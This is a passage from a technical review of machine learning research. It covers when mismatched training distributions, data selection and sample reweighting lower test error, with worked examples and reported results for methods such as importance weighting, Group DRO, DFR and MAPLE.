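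Training on a distribution that differs from the test distribution can also help for a computational reason. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows that an efficient learner can sometimes learn a class of Boolean functions from such a distribution but not from the test distribution itself.

### How long the gain lasts

These gains are compatible with the unlimited-data result, because the error of both mixes goes to zero as the budget grows. With 10,000 hours of study, the exam errors would be 0.020% and, for the best split, 0.016%. The best split still needs a fifth fewer hours to reach a given error, but the difference in the final score is negligible.

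Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, call this kind of gain "acceleration" and reserve "advancement" for a better result in the limit of unlimited data. They analysed a simple linear classifier tested equally on two domains, one of which had extra noise in its inputs. Training more on the noisier domain lowered the error when data were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as the amount of data grew. Language models with 160 million parameters behaved similarly when trained on seven kinds of text and tested equally on all seven. One of five tuned mixes was well ahead of equal sampling partway through training, but by the end none was clearly better than equal sampling.

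That experiment was a hard test for the allocation rule. Every component had an equal share of the test mix, so only differences in difficulty or learning speed could make a mismatched training mix better. An uneven test mix would leave more to gain, because some components would also be rarer than others.

### The skill-composition experiment

Medvedev and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer with about 50 million parameters. They created 100,000 named skills, each a random function that turns one digit into another. A test problem gives a starting digit and a list of skill names, and the model has to apply the skills in order, writing out each intermediate digit.

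The test problems draw skills from a power law with exponent 1.5, shifted slightly so that the most common skill makes up about 1% of steps. The rarest appears about once in nine million steps. One mistake makes the whole chain fail, so small differences in accuracy per step have a large effect on long problems. If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, the model solves about 60% of 50-step problems, and at 99.9% it solves about 95%. Under that independence assumption, the model solves the most problems when it minimises the average error per skill, weighted by how often each skill occurs in the test. Choosing the training mix is then like dividing study hours among topics.

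One experiment compared two training sets. The matched set contained only problems like those in the test, with chains of 10 to 50 skills and worked solutions. In the other, 30% of the sequences instead contained one-step examples, each using a skill drawn uniformly from all 100,000. Results are averages over five training runs.

| Skills in the test problem | Error level compared | Tokens needed, matched | Tokens needed, mismatched | Reported speed-up |
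|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 4.1 billion | 1.7 billion | 2.5× |
| 30 | 12% | 4.1 billion | 1.6 billion | 2.6× |
| 50 | 13% | 3.8 billion | 1.8 billion | 2.2× |

The size of the gain fits the theory, but the added examples differed from the matched set in two ways. They were spread evenly over the skills, and they were one-step exercises, which the matched set did not contain. One-step exercises may teach a skill in fewer tokens, since a chain problem names each skill twice, once in the question and once in the solution. A third training set, with one-step examples whose skills followed the power law, would have separated the two effects. The skills were also random and unrelated, so the experiment does not show how much a similar change would help with real mathematics problems, where skills overlap.

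### What the argument depends on

Using the allocation rule requires knowing or estimating the learning curves. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to five real data sets of images, book reviews, course records and census data. The exponent for a group's own data ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54 and often differed between groups in the same data set, whereas the simple rule assumes a single exponent. The fitted values were also unstable. With an exponent near 0.02, the rule would recommend almost no change from the test mix.

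However, rough estimates may be good enough. Rolf and colleagues found that overall error barely changed over a wide middle range of mixes, and in the image data it rose sharply only when one group nearly disappeared from the training set. They also fitted curves to a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and used the fits to choose the mix for a new, larger sample. They aimed to minimise error on the worse-off genre, so this did not directly test the rule for average error. On average, the chosen mix gave lower error on the worse-off genre than either the population's proportions or an even split, without raising overall error.

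Diminishing returns are also only a tendency. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured learning curves for many standard methods on 265 data sets, mostly small and tabular, and found that about 14% of the curves significantly broke this pattern. In some, error rose with more data, and in others it dropped suddenly after a flat stretch. This happened in 28% of the curves for a simple neural network and under 2% of those for decision trees. If a component's error stays flat until it has, say, 500 examples, a few extra examples don't help, and it may be better to give it either 500 or none.

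Real components are rarely independent either. The rule still holds under the simplest kind of transfer, where every training example helps every component by the same amount. Both Medvedev and colleagues and Rolf and colleagues show that this benefit drops out of the calculation because it depends only on the total N. More selective transfer can make a component's share irrelevant, so that shifting the mix toward it gains nothing. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a subgroup's share of the training data sometimes has no effect on the model's performance on that subgroup, and links this to how well the model's internal representation separates the subgroups.

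The most important condition for tuning weights is still the freedom to draw new examples. In the memorisation setting, reweighting data that are already collected has no effect, because the model has already memorised every fact in the sample and there are no examples of the missing facts to upweight. Rolf and colleagues found on real data that giving more weight to an under-represented group could help, but less than collecting a well-chosen mix of examples.

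Wang and colleagues cut their pool of text to 300 million tokens, so that equal sampling used up small sources such as Wikipedia and began to repeat them. The model trained with equal sampling overfitted those sources. All five tuned mixes drew on them less and ended with lower test loss.

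## Which individual examples should get more than their share?

The rule for dividing a budget among components gives no way to choose between examples within a component, because Medvedev and colleagues treat those examples as random draws. Yet two examples of the same kind can differ widely in how much they improve a model.

A straight-line fit can generalise better when some examples get more than their share of the training set. Suppose the true relation is y = θx, the labels carry random noise with variance σ², and test inputs are 1 or 2 with equal probability. Least squares estimates θ with variance σ²/Σxᵢ², so the prediction at x has an average squared error of x²σ²/Σxᵢ², measured against θx. If N training examples split evenly between 1 and 2, Σxᵢ² is 2.5N and the average test error is σ²/N. If all N are at x = 2, Σxᵢ² is 4N and the error is 0.625σ²/N. Leaving x = 1 out of training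 lowers the error by 37.5%, because noise at x = 2 shifts the slope only half as much as noise at x = 1. The reduction is the same for every value of θ.

Suppose the true relation bends slightly, y = θx + cx², while the model still fits a straight line. Even with unlimited data, the line has an error of 0.4c² if the training inputs are distributed like the test inputs. If all the training inputs are at 2, the error is 0.5c², because the line fits x = 2 exactly and misses x = 1 by c. Training only at 2 therefore gives a lower expected test error only while N is below 3.75σ²/c². If c is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, that is 375 examples.

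### The dual distribution

González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, made the general case that mismatched training data can give lower test error. González (2015), in *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the regression formula. For least squares with a fixed list of features, the expected error at a test input x, averaged over noise and target functions, is

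s² × misfit(x) + σ² × leverage(x) + σ²

The misfit measures how poorly the model's features approximate the features of the true function that the model lacks, and s is the typical size of the coefficients on those missing features, such as c above. The leverage measures how loosely the training inputs determine the prediction at x; for the straight line it is x²/Σxᵢ². The last term is noise in the test label, which no model can predict.

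González compared 31 distributions of inputs between −1 and 1, including bell curves, exponentials and two-humped mixtures, pairing each training distribution with each test distribution. With 500 examples, mismatched training data usually beat matched data in 14% of the pairs for classification and 21% for regression. The regression figure was 30% with 100 examples and 20% with 3,000. Most mismatches made results worse, and some of the gains were tiny. For a bell-curve test distribution with standard deviation 0.4, training inputs spread evenly over nearly the whole range gave an error of 1.0429σ², against 1.0440σ² for matched inputs. Excluding the unavoidable σ², the error fell by 2.5%.

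In the chapter *The dual distribution*, González looks for the training distribution that minimises expected test error for a given test distribution, averaged over random training sets of size N, and calls it the dual. Gradient descent finds the dual by raising an input's probability if training sets that contain it give lower error than average, and lowering it otherwise. At the optimum, every input still in use gives the same expected error, much as the last hour of study is worth the same on every topic in the exam example.

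The gains depend heavily on the test distribution. With 100 examples, a three-feature model and five-feature targets, the dual cut the error by 46% for an exponential test distribution, 21% for a narrow bell curve and 0.5% for a uniform one. This is probably because test inputs crowded into a small part of the range determine the model's coefficients poorly, while inputs further out, like those at x = 2, determine them better.

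González and Abu-Mostafa describe the advantage as independent of the target function. This is exactly true for coefficients on features that the model has, as it was for θ. For missing features, and for classification, it holds only on average. González's classification targets were the signs of random polynomials with one to five roots, and for any single target, another training distribution might do better. The dual still depends on the model, the sample size and the noise. In one of González's examples, it hardly moved as N went from 30 to 10,000, but it matched the test distribution when label noise was low. It also matched the test distribution, whatever the complexity of the target, when the features were Hermite polynomials, which suit a bell-curve distribution.

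González also tried the idea on 17 existing data sets, where weights had to replace new samples. This version raises one example's weight and measures the change in loss on labelled validation data, so it does use the target function. The method is similar to the hypergradient but cruder. Error fell on all six classification tasks, at best from 27.5% to 25.7%. On the eleven regression tasks, it fell slightly or not at all.

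These comparisons keep the learning method fixed, and *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* points out that a mismatch might help only by making up for a poor method. A poor method cannot explain the straight-line result, since no unbiased method is more accurate than least squares when the noise follows a bell curve. The paper gives an extreme case of unequal examples, using a class of functions that each have a hidden key of n bits. On each of n special inputs, the function's value is one bit of the key, and on all the others its values look random to any efficient learner. The n special inputs together reveal the whole function. The test inputs are drawn evenly from all 2ⁿ possibilities and almost never include the special ones, so an efficient learner trained on the test distribution learns almost nothing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist,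 which are easy to compute and hard to invert. A learner with unlimited computing time could work out the key from ordinary examples.

### The error formula for kernel regression

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) studies a setting closer to neural networks than least squares with a handful of features. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, as measured by a function called the kernel. Under certain conditions, very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression with a particular kernel.

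A kernel and a training distribution together split any function into a series of patterns. Pattern ρ has an eigenvalue η_ρ, and the larger the eigenvalue, the fewer examples it takes to learn the pattern. If the true function contains an amount a_ρ of it, the average model trained on P examples still misses

v_ρ = κ a_ρ / (P η_ρ + κ)

where κ acts as a regularisation strength that falls as P grows. The expected test error is then

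E = E₀ + ε² (γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ) + vᵀO′v

E₀ is the same model's error when it is tested on its training distribution. The second term comes from label noise with variance ε². γ and γ′ measure how much the predictions vary with the random choice of training examples, γ on the training distribution and γ′ on the test distribution. The third term depends on where it matters that the model misses part of the function.

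O′ is computed from the overlap matrix O, whose entries are products of two patterns averaged over the test distribution. If the average were taken over the training distribution, O would be the identity matrix, because there the patterns are uncorrelated and have the same average size. O′ is O minus (1 − γ′)/(1 − γ) times the identity, so it is zero when the two distributions agree. O has only positive eigenvalues, but O′ can have negative ones, which correspond to patterns that are weak among the test inputs. If the model's mistakes lie mostly in those patterns, vᵀO′v is negative. For example, with two patterns, eigenvalues of −0.5 and 0.5, and missed amounts of 0.4 and 0.1, vᵀO′v is −0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.1² = −0.075, so without label noise the test error is 0.075 lower than E₀.

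This improvement is relative to a test on the training distribution. It is easy to obtain if we can choose the test distribution, because we can put every test input where the model already does best. In practice, the test distribution is fixed and we choose the training data. Changing the training distribution changes the patterns, their eigenvalues, κ and E₀ all at once, so we can't tell from a negative eigenvalue whether the change helps. Canatar and colleagues minimise the whole formula numerically.

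### Gradient descent on handwritten digits

Their example uses images of 8s and 9s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with labels −1 and +1. The test distribution is uniform over a fixed pool of M images.

1. Give each image a number zᵢ, starting at zero, and apply a softmax to turn these numbers into sampling probabilities. At first, all the images are equally likely.
2. Compute the kernel's patterns and eigenvalues under these probabilities.
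3. Project the labels of all M images onto the patterns to get the amounts a_ρ.
4. Average the products of the patterns over the pool, counting every image equally, to get O, and solve for κ.
5. Put everything into the formula with P = 30. This predicts the average test error of models trained on 30 images drawn with these probabilities.
6. Differentiate the prediction with respect to the zᵢ, take a step downhill and start again from step 2.

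The formula replaces model training inside this loop. The gradient here is for the average over all the training sets that the probabilities could produce, whereas the hypergradients described earlier are for one training run on particular examples. The result is a rule for sampling images, with no multipliers on their losses.

Models trained on 30 images from the tuned distribution had lower error than models trained on 30 uniformly chosen ones, and the formula matched experiments with both kernel regression and a network 2,000 units wide. The favoured images look like ordinary 8s and 9s and lie near the centres of their classes. When Canatar and colleagues ranked the images by probability, higher-ranked images were closer on average to others of the same class, as measured by the kernel. This makes sense for a model trained on only 30 images, since an ordinary 8 resembles more of the other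 8s than an odd one does.

The tuned distribution suits only the sample size P it was tuned for. Its effective sample size settled near P, so with P = 30 nearly all the probability went to about 30 images. Drawing more than 30 mostly repeats them, so the error levels off, while the error from uniform sampling keeps falling. Distributions tuned for larger samples were flatter, and at P = 1,000 the favoured images no longer looked different from the neglected ones.

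Canatar and colleagues found a similar switch in linear regression with 60 relevant input directions, 40 of which carried nearly all of the signal. With fewer than 60 examples, training inputs that varied only in the 40 main directions gave lower error than inputs that varied in all 60. With more examples, the restricted inputs gave higher error because the model could never learn the signal in the other 20 directions.

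The digit gain is best read as an upper limit on what someone choosing 30 images before labelling them could achieve, because step 3 uses the label of every image in the pool, which is also the test set. Anyone with all those labels could train on the whole pool and would have no reason to pick 30. The method also requires the exact test distribution and an eigendecomposition that takes a lot of computation for large pools. For neural networks, it applies only where they behave like kernel regression.

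### When a selected subset beats the full set

The digits all had correct labels. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, analyse selection when some labels are wrong and the selector is imperfect. Inputs are random vectors with d independent, normally distributed coordinates, and the true label depends on which side of a flat boundary the input falls. A "generator" labels the training data using its own boundary, which may be tilted away from the true one. An "oracle" with a third boundary decides which examples to keep, so every sample weight is 0 or 1.

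An example counts as hard if it lies close to the oracle's boundary and easy if it lies far away. In a stricter version, the oracle also rejects any example whose label differs from its own. The learner fits a linear classifier to the remaining examples, using squared loss and a small penalty on large coefficients. A classifier whose boundary is tilted 18 degrees from the true one mislabels 10% of examples, and the oracle's error rate follows from its tilt in the same way. Dohmatob and colleagues derive the exact test error when the number of examples n and the dimension d are both large.

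If the labels and the oracle are both nearly perfect and data are plentiful, the best examples to keep, for any given fraction, are the hardest ones. A correct label near the boundary restricts where the boundary can lie more than a label far from it, which is compatible with many boundaries. In this model, training on only the hardest tenth reduces the test error to about 18% of its value after training on the full set, provided the tenth still contains many more examples than there are dimensions.

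Wrong labels reverse the advice to favour hard examples, because they cluster near the boundary. With the 18-degree tilt, 38% of labels are wrong at a distance of 0.1 standard deviations from the true boundary, but only 0.1% are wrong at a distance of 1. When the generator is poor and the oracle is excellent, the best way to keep a given fraction of the data is to keep the easiest examples. If the oracle also checks labels, hard examples become safer to keep, but only to the extent that the oracle avoids the generator's mistakes, since an oracle with the same boundary as the generator rejects nothing.

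Dohmatob and colleagues tested when it helps to drop examples entirely. They simulated strong and poor generators, each with little and with abundant data, and varied the fraction of hard examples kept. Training on the full set worked better in three of the four cases. A small subset of hard examples worked better only with abundant data and a strong generator. With little data, the kept examples are too few to determine the boundary in every dimension.

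For regression, the boundary between the two regimes is explicit. As long as the kept examples outnumber the dimensions, the error is

σ² d/(np − d) + c²

where p is the fraction kept and c² is now the squared distance between the generator's rule and the true one. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, keeping half of them raises the noise term from 0.11σ² to 0.25σ², whichever half it is. A subset can win only if it is smaller than d, and even then the oracle has to correct the generator. With noise-free labels and abundant data, this happens when the part of the generator's rule that lies along the oracle's direction is closer to the truth than the whole rule, and the remaining part is further away.

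Part of the gain from selection also comes from information already in the oracle. Inputs that all lie close to the oracle's boundary show where that boundary is, even without labels. Selecting with an oracle that has the true boundary therefore reveals much of the solution, as the complete set of labels did in the digit experiment.

Both lines of work favour safer examples when data are scarce, but "safe" has different meanings. The digits that Canatar and colleagues' method favours are typical of their class. The easy examples in the curation theory are the ones furthest from the boundary, and these can be quite untypical: an 8 with an extravagant loop may look nothing like a 9 and little like other 8s. Advice to start with easy examples could therefore mean either kind, and neither result supports the other directly. (Jain and colleagues' finding in favour of hard examples concerned the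 validation set, which is a different choice again.)

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the switch from easy to hard examples on ImageNet with a vision transformer. They trained a first model, then used it to label images and rank them by difficulty. Keeping easy examples worked better when the first model had trained on 160,000 images. When it had trained on all 1.2 million, keeping hard examples worked better and came close to the performance of training on the true labels. More data also made the first model's labels better, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of data size from that of label quality.

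They also retrained a model repeatedly on its own labels. Accuracy fell from round to round when training used every example, and held steady when it used only hard, valid ones. This agrees with the version of the theory in which the oracle checks labels, since unfiltered hard examples would be the most likely to pass the model's errors on to the next round.

Dohmatob and colleagues' account of language models is more speculative. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 selected problems scored 56.7%, against 53.3% with the 59,000 they were selected from and 50.2% with a different set of 114,000. But on the hardest questions, training on 1,000 problems gave 28.4%, against 64.9% for a million. Their explanation treats the base model as a strong generator on average questions and a weak one on the hardest. However, they fitted it to results that other groups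 had already published, and did not separately measure the base model's quality. The training sets differed in source as well as size, and on the hardest questions 10,000 problems gave a better score than 114,000.

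## What can reweighting achieve once the data are fixed?

Collecting data in a particular mix can lower test error even when reweighting existing data to the same mix raises it. In the straight-line example, collecting all N inputs at x = 2 gave an error of 0.625σ²/N, against σ²/N for an even split between 1 and 2. If the sample already has the even split, giving the x = 1 examples zero weight leaves only N/2 examples at x = 2 and raises the error to 1.25σ²/N, because the discarded examples, though less informative than the others, still carried some information.

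### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The simplest model is a single number estimated from n independent measurements that are all correct on average. If the weights wᵢ sum to one and measurement i has noise variance σᵢ², the weighted average has variance Σ wᵢ²σᵢ². When every measurement has the same noise variance σ², this equals σ² divided by the effective sample size, 1/Σ wᵢ². Equal weights are then best, because any others reduce the effective sample size below n.

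The Gauss–Markov theorem extends this to linear models with any number of parameters. It requires a correctly specified model, meaning that some setting of the parameters gives the true average label for every input, and uncorrelated noise with the same variance everywhere. Ordinary least squares, which weights all examples equally, then has the lowest variance of all unbiased estimates that are linear in the labels. This holds for the prediction at every input, so the target distribution makes no difference.

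If the noise varies between measurements, the best weights are proportional to 1/σᵢ². With 50 measurements of variance 1 and 50 of variance 4, equal weights give an error of 0.025, and dropping the noisier half gives 0.020. Inverse-variance weights give 0.016, because each noisier measurement still carries a quarter as much information as a less noisy one. These weights have an effective sample size of about 74, compared with 100 for equal weights, which would suggest a worse estimate, but that formula assumes equal noise.

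A shift in the test inputs does not call for weights when the model can represent the true relation. Suppose the true relation is a straight line through the origin and we fit only its slope. The training inputs are split evenly between 1 and 2, and every test input is at 1. Importance weights would drop the examples at 2 and give an error of 2σ²/N. Equal weights give 0.4σ²/N, a fifth as much, because the examples at 2 determine the slope more precisely than those at 1.

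Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved a much more general version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. If the model is correctly specified and the sample is large enough, ordinary maximum likelihood on the unweighted training data is optimal on the target, up to a constant factor, among all methods that see no target labels. This result covers linear and logistic regression. In this setting, their bound for importance weighting is never better than the one for maximum likelihood, and it requires a bounded density ratio.

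"Up to a constant factor" still leaves room for improvement, such as the 20% gain in the exam example, which was also a constant factor. Ge and colleagues also suggest that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. Even if they are, the theorem assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of large neural networks.

So reweighting can help only in cases these results exclude, where labels vary in quality, the model cannot express the true relation, or the target distribution differs from the sample's. A difference between target and sample matters mostly when the model is also too simple.

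### When the model is too simple

A straight line is again fitted to the bent relation y = θx + cx², but now all test inputs are at 1. With equal weights the fitted slope settles at θ + 1.8c, while the correct value at x = 1 is θ + c, so the squared error is 0.64c² + 0.4σ²/N. Importance weights remove the first term but raise the second to 2σ²/N. They give a lower error once N exceeds 2.5σ²/c², which is 250 examples if c is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. With fewer examples, equal weights do better even though the model is wrong and the test distribution has shifted.

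Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, turned this link into a test that can be run before choosing weights. In their game, a learner picks a model and an adversary picks a reweighting from an allowed set. If one model is best under every reweighting in the set, ordinary training finds such a model when data are plentiful, so no correction is needed. The test compares the worst-case loss of an ordinarily trained model with that of a model trained to minimise the worst-case loss. A clear difference means that weighting could help under some shift in the set.

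Wen and colleagues ran the test with linear models on eight small classification data sets, a fuel-economy data set and a set of cancer survival times. The difference was significant only for the liver-disorder data and for the fuel-economy data, where training and test cars came from different cities. Importance weighting also lowered the test loss in those two cases. On the other data sets it made no significant difference and sometimes raised the loss, even though they had built the shifted classification test sets largely from points that the model found hard.

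The significant differences disappeared when a more flexible model replaced the linear one. A better model can therefore be an alternative to weights. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) similarly advises medical researchers that uniform weights are enough for a correct model, while an over-constrained one benefits from weighting toward the target. The theory is less complete for over-constrained models. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), most earlier analyses assumed that the model class contains the true function.

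### Trading bias against variance

When a model is too simple and the target distribution differs from the training distribution, the best weights usually lie between equal weights and importance weights. Suppose a sample has 90 examples from a group with true mean 0 and 10 from a group with true mean 0.3, with noise variance 1. The model predicts the same number for every example, and we want it to be accurate only on the second group.

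Let p be the share of the total weight on the second group, spread evenly within it. The fitted number is 0.3p on average, so it misses the target by 0.3(1 − p). The expected squared error is the square of that miss plus the variance:

0.09(1 − p)² + p²/10 + (1 − p)²/90

| Weights | Second group's share p | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
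| Equal | 10% | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 100 |
| Best | 50% | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 36 |
| Importance | 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 10 |

Importance weights do worst, although they are the only ones that make the weighted training distribution match the target. They give no weight to 90 examples whose mean differs only slightly from the target's. The best weights put half the total on those 90 examples, even though the target does not contain their group. This adds some bias but raises the effective sample size from 10 to 36.

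Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, derived the general formula for two groups that differ by a constant. If the second group makes up a share p_tr of the sample and p_te of the target, the best share is approximately

p = (p_te + η p_tr)/(1 + η), with η = σ²(d + 1)/(n Δ² p_tr(1 − p_tr))

Here Δ is the gap between the groups, n the number of examples and d the number of other features the model has to fit. The best mix averages the target mix and the sample mix, and η sets how far it leans toward the sample. In the example, η is 1.23. With 1,000 examples in the same proportions, the best share rises to 90%, but the result is only slightly better than with importance weights (0.0090 versus 0.0100). With 100 examples and nine extra features, the best share drops to about 17%, close to equal weighting.

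Here the data are fixed, and the best weights give the rare group less than its share of the target, because upweighting its ten examples further mostly adds noise. This is the opposite of the exam example, where we could choose the data freely and the best mix gave the rare component more than its share of the test.

Fitting a separate number to each group would remove the bias. However, the second group's number would be estimated from ten examples, and its error would be 0.100, the same as with importance weights. The simple model does better because it also uses the larger group's examples.

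To get the error of 0.050 in the table, we also have to know the gap. The average of the second group has a standard error of 0.32, larger than the gap, so we can hardly estimate it from these data. Validation examples can help to choose p, but we could add them to the training set instead. Ten more training examples from the second group would also bring the error of plain importance weighting down to 0.050.

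### Tuning one weight per group

Holstege and colleagues tuned group weights on three standard benchmarks for sub-population shift, where the groups stay the same and their proportions change. Each benchmark has a label that usually goes together with an irrelevant attribute. Waterbirds consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and contradictions often contain words such as "never". The target gives every combination of label and attribute equal weight.

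Holstege and colleagues first fine-tuned a network, then froze it and retrained only the last layer, which is a logistic regression. Inverting the Hessian of such a small model is practical, so they could compute the hypergradient by implicit differentiation. The validation sets had 1,199, 19,867 and 20,000 examples. They came from a random split and so had the same mix as the training data, so the researchers applied importance weights to the validation loss to make it estimate the loss on the target distribution. The noise from the importance weights then affects only the choice of four group weights, whereas in ordinary importance weighting it affects every parameter of the classifier.

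They compared five existing methods with tuned versions of the same methods. Group weighting makes all groups count equally, and subsampling discards examples from the larger groups. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) averages several models trained on balanced subsamples of the validation set. Group DRO repeatedly shifts weight toward the group with the highest loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) upweights examples that an earlier model got wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, averaged over five runs.

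| Method | Waterbirds, standard → tuned | CelebA, standard → tuned | MultiNLI, standard → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group weighting | 82.6 → 85.4% | 85.7 → 87.0% | 72.1 → 76.1% |
| Subsampling | 81.9 → 85.5% | 87.6 → 83.3% | 73.1 → 74.2% |
| DFR | 82.3 → 84.0% | 81.0 → 81.2% | 78.2 → 79.7% |
| Group DRO | 84.3 → 88.5% | 85.3 → 89.7% | 75.7 → 76.4% |
| JTT | 79.3 → 84.9% | 79.2 → 75.6% | 72.4 → 76.2% |

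Only the last two rows were tuned for worst-group accuracy. The first three were tuned for average accuracy over equally weighted groups, and their gains on that measure were mostly small, such as 1.1 points for group weighting on Waterbirds and 0.2 on CelebA. On the measure each method was tuned for, 12 of the 15 gains were significant, but by a lenient standard (a one-sided test at the 10% level). JTT on CelebA got worse because the search failed to find good weights even for the validation set. Subsampling on CelebA lost 4.3 points of worst-group accuracy, while its average accuracy hardly changed.

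Going by the formula, gains should be largest when data are scarce, and this is roughly what happened. When Holstege and colleagues shrank the CelebA training and validation sets together, the advantage of tuned group weights peaked at about a tenth of the original size. It was smaller at a twentieth, probably because the validation set had become too small to choose weights reliably. The baselines did not include the simplest use of the validation examples, which is to add them to the training set.

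### Tuning one weight per example

*Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents MAPLE, a method that gives every training example its own weight. MAPLE trains a network on the weighted data, measures a robustness objective on the validation set, and updates the weights with a one-step hypergradient. It then repeats the process with a new network, for 50 to 100 rounds in all.

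Two of their benchmarks contain deliberately misleading clues. In ColoredObject, photographed objects appear on coloured backgrounds, and in CIFARMNIST each photograph is joined to a handwritten digit. The background or digit agrees with the label in 99.9% of examples in one part of the training data and 70% in another, but in only 10% of the test data. The validation set is a tenth of the training data, so it contains no examples from the test distribution. A model that relies on the clue behaves differently in the two parts of the training data, and the objective penalises that difference.

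| Training method (ResNet-18) | ColoredObject, shifted test accuracy | CIFARMNIST, shifted test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, same objective applied to the network | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| SparseIRM, the strongest earlier method | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| MAPLE | 87.4% | 82.9% |
| Trained without the misleading clue | 87.9% | 83.7% |

MAPLE's result on CIFARMNIST is impressive because it nearly matches a network trained without the misleading digits. But it depends on having training data divided into labelled parts where the digit's reliability clearly differs. With only the 99.9% part, the validation loss would barely penalise a model for relying on the digit.

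Zhou and colleagues used a small validation set with group labels and minimised the average loss on the worst 20% of validation examples. Worst-group accuracy was 91.7% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for equal weights and 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set, reached 91.4% and 88.9%. However, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 89.0% on CelebA.

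The learned weights did not balance the groups. On CelebA, blond men and dark-haired men each received about 20% of the total weight, and the two groups of women about 30% each. If the weights were equal within each group, the effective sample size would be about 29,000, compared with about 20,000 for a balanced mix, mainly because the 1,387 blond men receive 20% of the weight instead of 25%. The weights also transferred to a larger network. On Waterbirds, weights tuned with ResNet-18 gave 91.2% worst-group accuracy when used to train that network and 91.6% when used to train ResNet-50.

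Zhou and colleagues argue that tuning weights overfits less than training a network on the robust objective directly, because there are fewer weights than parameters. Their theorem bounds overfitting by M√(2 ln(2|W|/δ)/n), where |W| is the number of weightings to choose from, n the number of validation examples, δ the allowed chance of failure, and M the range of the risk. If each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training examples could take only two possible weights, there would be 2⁴⁷⁹⁵ weightings, and with 1,199 validation examples the bound would be more than 2M, which guarantees nothing. The theorem is useful for a handful of group weights, but per-example weights have to be tested in experiments.

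Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) later reported less favourable results for MAPLE in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*. They reimplemented it and extended it to MultiNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where its worst-group accuracy was 72.7% and 64.1%. DFR, which simply retrains the last layer on a balanced part of the validation set, reached 74.7% and 70.1%. DFR was also slightly ahead on Waterbirds and CelebA.

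Qiao and colleagues' method combines the two ideas. It trains the network on about 90% of the training data, then retrains the last layer on the remaining examples with a tuned weight for each. They use half of the original validation set to tune the weights and the other half to choose among the resulting models, because using the same examples for both easily led to overfitting. Worst-group accuracy averaged 82.5% over the four data sets, against 81.5% for DFR. Accuracy fell to 79.4% when they left the Hessian out of the hypergradient, so the one-step shortcut may explain some of MAPLE's weakness. The one-point gain over DFR is small for a method that tunes thousands of weights, and DFR did better on CelebA, with 88.3% against 87.0%.

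Another approach is to tune how far the weights may move from equal. Group DRO can penalise the distance between the group weights and uniform ones, and practitioners usually choose the penalty's strength by training a model for each candidate value. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, instead adjust the strength by gradient descent on validation loss. The procedure may still overfit, because the same validation loss also trains the network's earlier layers.

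### Removing wrong labels is a different gain

Tuned weights often produce much larger gains in experiments with corrupted labels, because they can reduce the influence of the bad data. Suppose 100 measurements have noise variance 1, and 20 of them are also shifted by 1. Averaging them with equal weights gives an expected squared error of 0.05, with 0.04 from the shift and 0.01 from noise. Giving the 20 bad measurements zero weight reduces the error to 1/80, or 0.0125.

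With 10,000 measurements in the same proportions, the errors would be 0.0401 and 0.000125. The advantage of removing mistakes grows with the sample, whereas the advantage of the best weights over importance weights in the two-group example shrinks. This fits the unlimited-data result, because a clean target contains no mislabelled examples. Their importance weight is therefore zero, and removing them brings the weighted training distribution closer to the target.

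Qiao and colleagues tested this by flipping up to 40% of the labels in the examples used to retrain the last layer, while leaving the validation labels correct. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, nearly all the mislabelled examples from the small groups got weights close to zero, while correctly labelled ones from the same groups gained weight. A rule that upweights whole groups would have upweighted the mislabelled examples too.

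In one experiment, ScaleBiO also shifted nearly all the weight away from a source with corrupted answers. This shows that tuning weights against validation loss can identify bad data, but it doesn't show that deliberately mismatching clean training data and the target lowers test error.

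## When does reweighting leave the trained model unchanged?

In the worked examples so far, the model could not fit every training example, and the weights determined which errors it accepted. A large neural network can usually fit every example exactly, which is called interpolation. If one setting of the parameters brings every example's loss to zero, it minimises the weighted loss for any non-negative weights. Positive weights could still affect which perfect fit training reaches, but in several common settings they don't.

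### Linear regression with more parameters than examples

Suppose a linear model predicts θ·x and trains on half the squared error. Each step of gradient descent changes θ by

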